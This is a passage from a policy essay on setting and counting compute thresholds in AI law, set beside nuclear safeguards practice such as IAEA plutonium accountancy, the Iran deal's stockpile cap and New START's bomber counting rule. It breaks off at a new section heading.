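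Hooker's point about computation after training has become more important since 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that if a model can do better by computing for longer on each answer, a user could make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. But a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times the usual computation, might be unable to use most of it without substantial further research. Counting computation after training toward the threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

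Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay neglected the purpose of thresholds. If crossing the threshold leads only to a report and some tests, the regulator does not need an exact forecast, just a rough ranking that puts the most capable models near the top. That seems right, but the tests can correct only false positives, because nobody tests the models below the threshold, including any dangerous ones. The European Commission can designate such a model as an exception, whereas California defines a frontier model by compute alone. Hooker's evidence is therefore most damaging to laws that have no other way to cover dangerous models below the threshold.

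### The thresholds and their status

The table shows where the main thresholds stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | In effect since August 2025 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
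| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Non-binding guidance since July 2025 | An indication that the model is general-purpose. Providers of such models must give information to companies that build on them and have a copyright policy |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Companies had to notify the government, describe their security measures and share safety test results |
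| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and submit risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Developers above $500 million must also register every two years |
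| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Similar duties to New York's, with yearly registration and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit for developers above $500 million |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, except the article on fines, took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The lower EU figure comes from non-binding guidelines, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

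The definitions in the three state laws are "materially identical", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three consider both the model's training compute and the company's revenue. A start-up with little revenue that has raised enough money to train a model above 10^26 operations must publish reports on its models and disclose incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. Illinois's audit requirement is the first of its kind in the United States. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

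The federal government opposes these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. New York's governor still signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July.

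### How legislators arrived at the values

Hooker found in 2024 that no policy with a compute threshold had justified the number it chose. The best available explanation is how the thresholds compared with the models that existed at the time. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that the most advanced models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. No developer had officially reported a model above the US threshold of 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered Inflection-2, according to official figures, and probably GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

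Heim and Koessler see two strategies. Under the US order, the government would have learned about the next generation of models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. The EU's threshold also covers the leading existing models, so that the Commission can check their developers' assurances. A third option, a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25, would have given a larger margin of safety but placed duties on many more developers whose models might prove harmless.

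The wording of the laws supports this reading. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so whether a model qualifies depends on how it compares with others. California's legislature wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

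The 10^26 threshold appeared in the US order in October 2023 and then in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The order is no longer in force, but three state laws use the same number. SB 1047 also had a cost test, covering only models that cost more than $100 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An earlier version of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, set the same figure for the cost of a model's compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model would have needed more compute to meet the cost test than to meet the 10^26 threshold. The cost test would also have exempted larger and larger runs as computing became cheaper. The final laws use the company's revenue instead.

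Copying a threshold from another law lets a developer prepare for several laws at once. California's review procedure takes this kind of consistency into account. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider five factors, which are similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The definition must also reflect the scientific literature, but none of the five factors directly concerns how dangerous the models above the threshold are.

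The Commission first proposed 10^22 operations for the lower EU threshold and settled on 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By the formula for dense models, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the separate US threshold for biology sixfold without appearing to be much riskier than earlier models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether biology should have a compute threshold, because researchers had not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools.

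### A relative number and a physical one

The plutonium value and the compute thresholds both contain a good deal of judgement, but experiments can challenge only the plutonium value. When Cochran and Paine said that 8 kg of plutonium was too much, they could point to test explosions that had used less. The EU and the United States chose compute values ten times apart, a wider gap than the one between 8 kg and the 1 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed, yet no experiment could show that either was wrong. Each compute value marked a place in a ranking of models, and the authorities wanted to look at different parts of the ranking, so the two values were not estimates of the same thing.

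A ranking of models also changes when new ones appear, whereas the amount of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb is fixed at 6.1 kg. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, new models take about 20 months to exceed a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing model.

Skill reduces both the plutonium needed for a weapon and the compute needed for an AI model, though at very different rates. Cochran and Paine estimated that a highly skilled designer needs half as much plutonium as a beginner for a 20-kiloton weapon. For language models, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same performance every nine months. At that rate, a developer would need only a sixteenth of the original compute after three years.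 Nobody has established a minimum for compute comparable to the physical minimum for plutonium.

A relative threshold suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative. It suits California's law less well, because the legislature defined catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by the number of casualties or by damage of more than $1 billion. A model can be capable of causing that much harm whether or not other models are more advanced.

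### Compute limits in draft treaties

Some proposals would ban training outright above a compute threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times that much. The agreement would also place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring.

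A state that hid a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly train a forbidden model on it. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so even at full speed they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. To train the model faster, the state would have to hide a much larger cluster or link several small ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for "pause thresholds" based on compute. It acknowledges that compute is an indirect measure but says tests of a model's abilities are unsuitable as the main threshold, because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues instead that compute is too imperfect a proxy to use in deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

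If governments ban training runs above a compute threshold, they need to set it well below the level at which they expect danger. When a reporting threshold is slightly too high, the regulator may learn this from the reports it receives and can lower the threshold. But when a ban's threshold is too high, a developer can lawfully train a dangerous model, and that model may be the first sign of the mistake.

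Suppose that negotiators expect models to become dangerous at 10^26 operations with present methods. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a factor of about ten for future improvements made after training. If the parties would need three years to agree on an amendment, better algorithms could reduce the necessary compute by another factor of 16. The limit would then be:

10^26 ÷ (10 × 16) ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

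The starting figure is invented, so the result is not evidence for MIRI's limit, but it illustrates how a ban's threshold could be more than a hundred times lower than a reporting threshold aimed at the same danger.

The margin also gives other parties more time to respond if one breaks the agreement. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed performs 10^25 operations in about three days. If training became dangerous at 10^26 operations and the limit were 9 × 10^25, a developer with that cluster could go from the limit to the dangerous level in three days. With a limit of 10^24, that would take about 29 days. The IAEA's timeliness goals rest on the same reasoning.

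The cost of a ban pulls the other way. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, since a low one would stop a lot of harmless work. A simple calculation can reconcile this with the need for a margin. Let c be the cost of applying the rule to a harmless model, and L the harm that the rule prevents when it catches a dangerous one. Catching a model is worthwhile if the probability that it is dangerous is greater than:

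c ÷ (c + L)

Suppose a reporting rule imposes a burden (c) of 1 unit on each harmless model it covers and prevents a harm (L) of 99 units for each dangerous one. It should cover models with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A ban imposes a far larger burden, say 1,000 units per harmless model. If it prevents a harm of 9,000, the required probability rises to 10 per cent, and the ban should have a higher compute threshold than the reporting rule, as Heim and Koessler recommend. If it prevents a harm of 999,000, the required probability falls to 0.1 per cent, and the ban should have the lower threshold. MIRI believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, so in its view L is larger still. A government that expects serious but recoverable accidents would have little reason to accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

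## Writing the counting rules

A threshold can't be applied until a counting rule specifies what counts toward it. A threshold of 10^26 operations can cover different models depending on whether developers count only a model's first training run or also years of later work on it. Arms control negotiators have dealt with this problem for much longer, and one of the counting rules they adopted was deliberately inaccurate.

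### What goes into the total

Most language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The developer may then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results.

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just above California's threshold, but neither stage reaches it alone. SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", so this is a frontier model. The law does not define "material". In the EU, this counting rule would not change the result, because the pretraining alone is eight times the threshold of 10^25.

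The EU's rule is broader. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers, the companies that put a model on the market, should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to make synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not count the compute used to make publicly available synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public material.

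Providers may also leave out safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments. In distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", they may leave out the teacher's training. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may need to count it. Otherwise a developer could train a very large teacher and release only a student that has similar abilities but falls below the threshold.

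The Commission had received different advice on synthetic data. In a study for its Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting only operations that update the final model's parameters or produce training signals specific to that model. They would leave out reusable synthetic data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it. They acknowledged that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

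The table applies both rules to an invented model. All amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Activity | Compute spent | Counted under the EU guidelines | Counted by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Training the teacher model | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 2 | 0 | 0 |
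| **Total** | **33** | **11** | **7** |

The Commission would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities. Under the experts' rule, the model would fall well below the threshold, even though its developer used more than three times that much compute in total.

The choice can matter far more than this. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the resulting position took about 10^11. They would count both, since the positions were useful mainly to the program that generated them. A rule that counted only training would have missed more than 99 per cent of the operations. Reinforcement learning for language models can have a similar structure, because the model must write answers before it can learn from them.

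The total excludes the same kind of computation once a model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs to answer its users.

Combined models raise another question. If a developer builds one larger model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 operations, the total could be the sum, 10^26, or the largest single amount, 10^25. By the sum, the combined model is ten times over the EU threshold. By the maximum it is exactly at the threshold and escapes the presumption, which applies only above it. Erben and colleagues preferred the maximum here, because such a model draws on abilities that its parts already have, but they admitted that a developer could use it to hide compute. If the developer instead merges the parameters of models trained on different data into a single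 set, they would add up the compute, counting any shared base model once. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train the combined weights, which points to the sum in both cases. (Weights are the main kind of parameter.)

A counting rule should also specify how exact the total has to be. Providers in the EU may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore be within the guidelines even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Providers must also record their assumptions and keep monitoring their use of compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

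### When the count starts and stops

The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards, even after release. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore cross the threshold after three updates of 4 × 10^23 operations each. Without such a rule, a provider could call each update a new model and restart the count at zero.

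A running total creates paperwork, because developers may release many versions of one model. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several versions exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in each period, such as every six months. This limits the number of reports without resetting the count, but an unreported version that is weaker overall could still be more dangerous in one respect.

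California's law also uses a yearly count, but of revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. On 1 January, a developer can therefore become obliged to publish a safety framework without having changed its models.

The IAEA's quantity goal also covers a limited period, usually a year. A state that removed 5 kg of plutonium in one year and 5 kg in the next would have more than the 8 kg that counts as one significant quantity (SQ), though neither year's loss would reach that amount. Inspectors could look for this by adding up several years' results, but the measurement errors would accumulate too.

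The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the problem of choosing a counting period by capping Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Iran could produce enriched uranium continuously as long as the stockpile never exceeded the cap, and it could export or dilute the surplus to stay within the limit.

### Whose work to add together

Many companies build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and retrain. Lawmakers must decide whether to count the new training together with the original run or separately.

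The EU treats modifications separately. A company that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission chose a ratio because training on the same additional data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones.

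One third is a high threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company modifying it would need about 1.3 × 10^25 to reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of that model on example answers took 3.5 × 10^23, or about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rule is meant to exclude most fine-tuning. A company that crosses the threshold need only document its own changes, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for models with systemic risk.

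If a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter of the amount that would apply to the Llama model. The fallback is therefore stricter than the ordinary rule for these large models, but customers can use the ordinary rule if the original developer publishes its compute figure.

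A threshold of one third may be too high to catch some important changes. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 model, in which training for step-by-step reasoning took roughly 20 per cent of the compute and pretraining 80 per cent, yet the reasoning stage brought disproportionately large gains. A company that gave someone else's model the same reasoning training would use only a quarter of the original compute. The Commission can still treat the company as a provider, because the ratio is only an indication and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that relied on the ratio alone might not expect this.

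Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also do not specify whether successive modifications should be counted together. Two rounds of 20 per cent each would exceed a third together but not separately. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces such uncertainties to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model, which leaves open whether some modified models escape regulation.

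### The dilemma over fine-tuned models

In California the same question has no agreed answer. Curl describes what could go wrong either way, using the example of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the original training had taken more than 10^26 operations, a cumulative count could make Airbnb a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it had crossed the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used.

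If companies counted only their own fine-tuning, Airbnb would be free of these duties, but so would companies whose main product is AI. Curl's examples include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the chatbot company Character.AI. Such a company could fine-tune an open model and offer capabilities close to the frontier with little oversight.

The wording of SB 53 supports both readings. The law counts the original run toward a frontier model's compute, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. On a literal reading, Airbnb could own a frontier model without being a frontier developer, since Alibaba did most of the computing. The law includes affiliates when measuring a developer's revenue but does not mention them when measuring compute. If one subsidiary did the 8 × 10^25 of pretraining in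 the earlier example and a sister company did the 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether either would be a frontier developer.

Curl proposes counting cumulatively but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that it covers Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Officials would then have to judge what is substantial, the kind of question a number was supposed to avoid. The California Department of Technology, which collected public comments on the definitions until June 2026, can only recommend such a change to the legislature. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would instead have given fine-tuned versions of covered models their own compute threshold.

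The EU's approach seems the better starting point, because a company that adapts a model can describe its own changes but may know little about the original training. Separate counting also does little harm if the original developer has already tested the model and reported on it. It is more harmful when that developer is outside the law's reach or has ignored it, because nobody may have assessed the model. A drafter could address this by requiring companies that deploy a frontier model to check whether its developer has published the required reports, and to assess the model themselves if not.

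### One facility or the whole state

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA looks for the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material at each facility, but a state could collect that much by taking smaller amounts from several facilities.

Whether spreading a theft across several stores helps the state depends on the form of the material. Suppose there are four plutonium stores, each holding 100 one-kilogram containers, and an inspector opens 25 containers per store. Emptying eight containers in one store carries the 91 per cent risk of detection worked out earlier. If the state instead empties two in each store, the risk is only 44 per cent at any one store, but 90 per cent across all four. The state therefore gains almost nothing by spreading the theft, as long as inspectors treat a single empty container as a serious matter.

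Inspectors cannot count containers in this way at plants that process powder or liquid. A loss of 2 kg may be smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so inspectors at each plant could reasonably attribute it to error. Four plants might each have acceptable accounts while the country was missing 8 kg. One large diversion would be easier to detect, though it would also give the state its material sooner. The risk that small losses add up is a reason to examine the results of all plants together as well as separately. The Agency's more recent analysis of a state's possible routes to a weapon encourages this.

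### Exemptions and the Iran deal

Exemptions need a counting rule too. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask the Agency to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium is normally 1 kg in total for the whole state. If the limit applied to each facility instead, a state with eight facilities could exempt 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity (SQ).

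The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, shows how much such details can matter. It limited Iran's enriched uranium stockpile for 15 years to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas, is only about two-thirds uranium by weight. The cap was therefore 202.8 kg of uranium, and a stock containing 250 kg of uranium would have exceeded it.

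Some material did not count at all, such as Russian-made fuel assemblies for Iran's Russian-supplied reactors. The Joint Commission, through which the parties supervised the deal, later excluded other uranium that it considered unrecoverable, including some in waste. This made technical sense, because material that nobody can recover is of no use for a bomb. But the Commission at first kept its decisions confidential, so outsiders knew the published cap but not what the official total left out. The parties released the decisions in December 2016, after critics accused them of creating secret loopholes.

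The deal also covered heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The parties estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for export. The IAEA found 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November. These excesses, of at most 0.7 per cent, did not bring Iran noticeably closer to a weapon, but both led to a dispute about compliance. The text gave no margin for small excesses and left room to argue over whether an estimate of needs was a strict limit. Critics also objected that Iran still controlled some of the heavy water it had shipped to Oman, so the count depended on whether location or ownership mattered.

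These disputes did not end the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 for broader reasons, and Iran deliberately exceeded the uranium cap in July 2019.

### A bomber that counts as one warhead

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that entered into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The parties counted the warheads installed on each missile, and inspectors could check a missile at short notice. They counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. An American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 40 B-52s could carry 800 weapons but added only 40 to the total.

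The negotiators knew this was inaccurate. In peacetime both countries kept their bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector counting the weapons on the aircraft would have found none. Counting every weapon available to the bombers would have meant inspecting the storage bunkers, which the treaty did not provide for. But each side could count the other's bombers. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less suited to a surprise attack than missiles, so the negotiators had less reason to insist on an exact figure.

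The previous treaty, START I of 1991, counted most American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads each and most Soviet ones as eight. The same 40 B-52s, with the same weapons, would have counted as 400 warheads under START I, ten times as many as under New START. Comparing the two treaties' warhead limits without considering their counting rules would therefore be misleading.

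The convention worked because both sides knew about the error and it applied to both. Each could use its own intelligence to estimate the other's real bomber arsenal. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

AI rules contain a milder simplification of this kind. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every computing operation equally, even though operations on numbers with fewer digits are faster and cheaper. This spares developers a complicated conversion, and Erben and colleagues report that the number of digits makes little difference to a model's capabilities if the number of operations is the same.

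### Questions to settle before the number

Before fixing a value, a drafter could give the proposed rule and the records of a few real cases to two people who have not discussed them. If their totals fall on opposite sides of the line, the rule probably leaves one of these questions open:

- Does a new technique count until someone excludes it, or only once someone has added it to the list?
- In what unit and form does the total have to be, and how far may an estimate be wrong?
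- Does the count ever return to zero, and can a party bring that about by renaming its product or waiting for a new year?
- When two parties each do part of the work, whose total increases, and can that party obtain the other's figures?
- Who can grant exemptions, is there a limit on their sum, and will outsiders be able to see them?
- Can a party tell before it acts which side of the line it will be on?
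- If an exact count is impossible to verify, is there a cruder one that both sides can check, and would its error tempt anyone to build more of what it undercounts?

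## Measuring against the line: error, false alarms and time

A counting rule specifies what belongs in a total. Someone still has to measure that total, and the measurement error may be larger than the amount inspectors are trying to detect. This is a constant problem at plants that process plutonium as powder or liquid.

### Material unaccounted for

The operator of such a plant usually closes its books once a year, by cleaning out the equipment and measuring everything on hand. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then:

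MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 210 kg at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. In a store of countable items MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. In a bulk plant the IAEA expects some difference, which can be a gain. In 2005 the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan found 0.6 kg more plutonium than expected from its books, according to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*.

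Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF could arise from error alone. They combine the uncertainties of all the measurements into a standard deviation, written σ (sigma). If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of results fall within one σ of zero and 95 per cent within two. They then choose an alarm level, above which they treat the MUF as statistically significant. The false-alarm probability is the chance that error alone pushes the MUF over that level, and the detection probability is the chance that a real loss of a given size does.

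The IAEA publishes the σ it expects at each type of plant, as a share of the material handled. This σ is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The Agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, and the 2022 edition of its glossary still lists them.

### One per cent of eight tonnes

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Such fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so the plant would handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium annually. With a 1 per cent error and a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the calculation runs as follows:

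σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

alarm level = 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg

The multiplier is 1.645 because 5 per cent of a bell curve's area lies more than 1.645 σ above the mean. If a state removes 8 kg, one significant quantity (SQ), the expected MUF rises from zero to 8 kg, and the chance of exceeding the alarm level of 132 kg rises from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. To be detected 95 per cent of the time, a loss must be another 1.645 σ above the alarm level, or about 263 kg (33 SQs).

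Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar estimate for Rokkasho in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that Miller arrived at 246 kg, using the IAEA's own formula:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × material handled

The Agency had used this formula to set an "accountancy verification goal" for each plant, based on what its instruments could achieve. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that this lowered the Agency's standard to match its performance. The goal had disappeared from the Agency's criteria by 1991, and Lyman suspected that its removal mainly concealed how poor the performance was. That left the nominal goal of 8 kg, which a yearly balance could meet only if σ fell to 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per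 cent of the plutonium handled.

Lyman also argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport passengers have done since the attacks of September 2001. But Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. For a yearly balance at a plant of this size, the choice of false-alarm rate hardly matters. If inspectors allowed a false-alarm probability of 20 per cent, they would detect an 8 kg loss 23 per cent of the time, so an alarm would still be almost no evidence that material was missing. Only a smaller σ would make alarms more informative.

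### Closing the books every month

A shorter accounting period gives a smaller σ. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg of plutonium, so a 1 per cent error gives a σ of 6.7 kg and an alarm level of 11 kg. If a state takes 8 kg all at once, the detection probability rises to 33 per cent, and any alarm comes within weeks instead of at the end of the year.

The drawback is more false alarms. With a 5 per cent chance each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. Inspectors could bring this back to 5 per cent by raising the monthly alarm level to 17.5 kg, but they would then detect the 8 kg loss only 8 per cent of the time. They would learn of a loss sooner but would be hardly more likely to detect it.

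| Balance | σ | Alarm level | False alarm in a year | Detection of an abrupt 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 80 kg | 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 263 kg |
| Yearly, stricter alarm | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1% | 1% | 318 kg |
| Monthly | 6.7 kg | 11 kg | 46% | 33% | 22 kg |
| Monthly, stricter alarm | 6.7 kg | 17.5 kg | 5% | 8% | 29 kg |

Monthly balances are much worse at revealing a slow loss. If the state takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, the chance of at least one alarm during the year is 53 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if it takes nothing. Adding up the 12 results would help if the errors were random, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The σ for the year would then be 23 kg instead of 80 kg, though the detection probability would still be only 10 per cent. But an instrument that reads 1 per cent high in January may well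 read 1 per cent high in June, and repeating the measurement does not reduce this kind of systematic error.

The calculation also makes the monthly method look better than it is, because it ignores the plutonium inside the equipment, which the operator has to measure however short the period is. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, according to Kuperman and colleagues, so frequent inventories would leave little time for production. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant runs. *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods* describes monthly balances of this kind for Rokkasho.

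Specialists disagree about how well this would work. Kikuchi and Masuda, in *A consideration about Solution Monitoring application*, expected the Rokkasho system to detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg within a month, but doubted that it could detect a protracted one. *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* gives a low probability of detecting 8 kg even with the most optimistic methods. To detect the abrupt loss 95 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent monthly false-alarm probability, the plant would need a monthly σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.36 per cent of the plutonium handled. Kikuchi and Masuda's expectation therefore depends on measurements almost three times as accurate as the IAEA expects.

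### The record at Tokai and Rokkasho

Rokkasho has no commercial operating record to settle the question, though the smaller plants at Tokai do have an operating record. Rokkasho's completion was still being repeatedly postponed in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected. Japan's science ministry explained that the shortfall was a shipper/receiver difference, which is not strictly material unaccounted for (MUF). It was the gap between what power stations calculated they had sent and what the plant measured in its input tank. Such calculations can be 5 to 10 per cent out, so they are a poor baseline for detecting a few missing kilograms.

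By April the ministry had accounted for 147 kg. Of this, 106 kg had reached the liquid waste tanks by a route that bypassed the input tank, 29 kg had decayed before measurement, and 12 kg had stuck to discarded fuel tubing. That left 59 kg unaccounted for out of the 6.9 tonnes processed (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). The ministry considered 59 kg reasonable given the errors of calculation and measurement. Lyman wondered how the ministry could be so precise about plutonium in waste and tubing, where it is notoriously hard to measure.

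A systematic error of 1 per cent would produce a difference of 69 kg, so 59 kg is statistically unremarkable, even though it is more than seven SQs. Measurement error could therefore explain the whole difference, but the statistics cannot establish that it did. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, and the ministry cited seals, cameras and inspections as further grounds for that judgement.

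Inspectors and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the liquid waste, and by 1998 the results had shown differences from the operator's figures, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The revised accounts followed five years later, a delay the ministry regretted.

At a separate plant in Tokai that made plutonium fuel, powder collected in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the trapped powder only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so even if all of the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, inspectors could not rule out the loss of an SQ. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent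 $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

An accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant provided a rare test with a real loss. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 SQs. The leak had lasted eight months when the plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, and they needed another month to confirm it. They still noticed before anyone responsible for safety did. But four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described Thorp's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational.

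### What seals, cameras and sensors add

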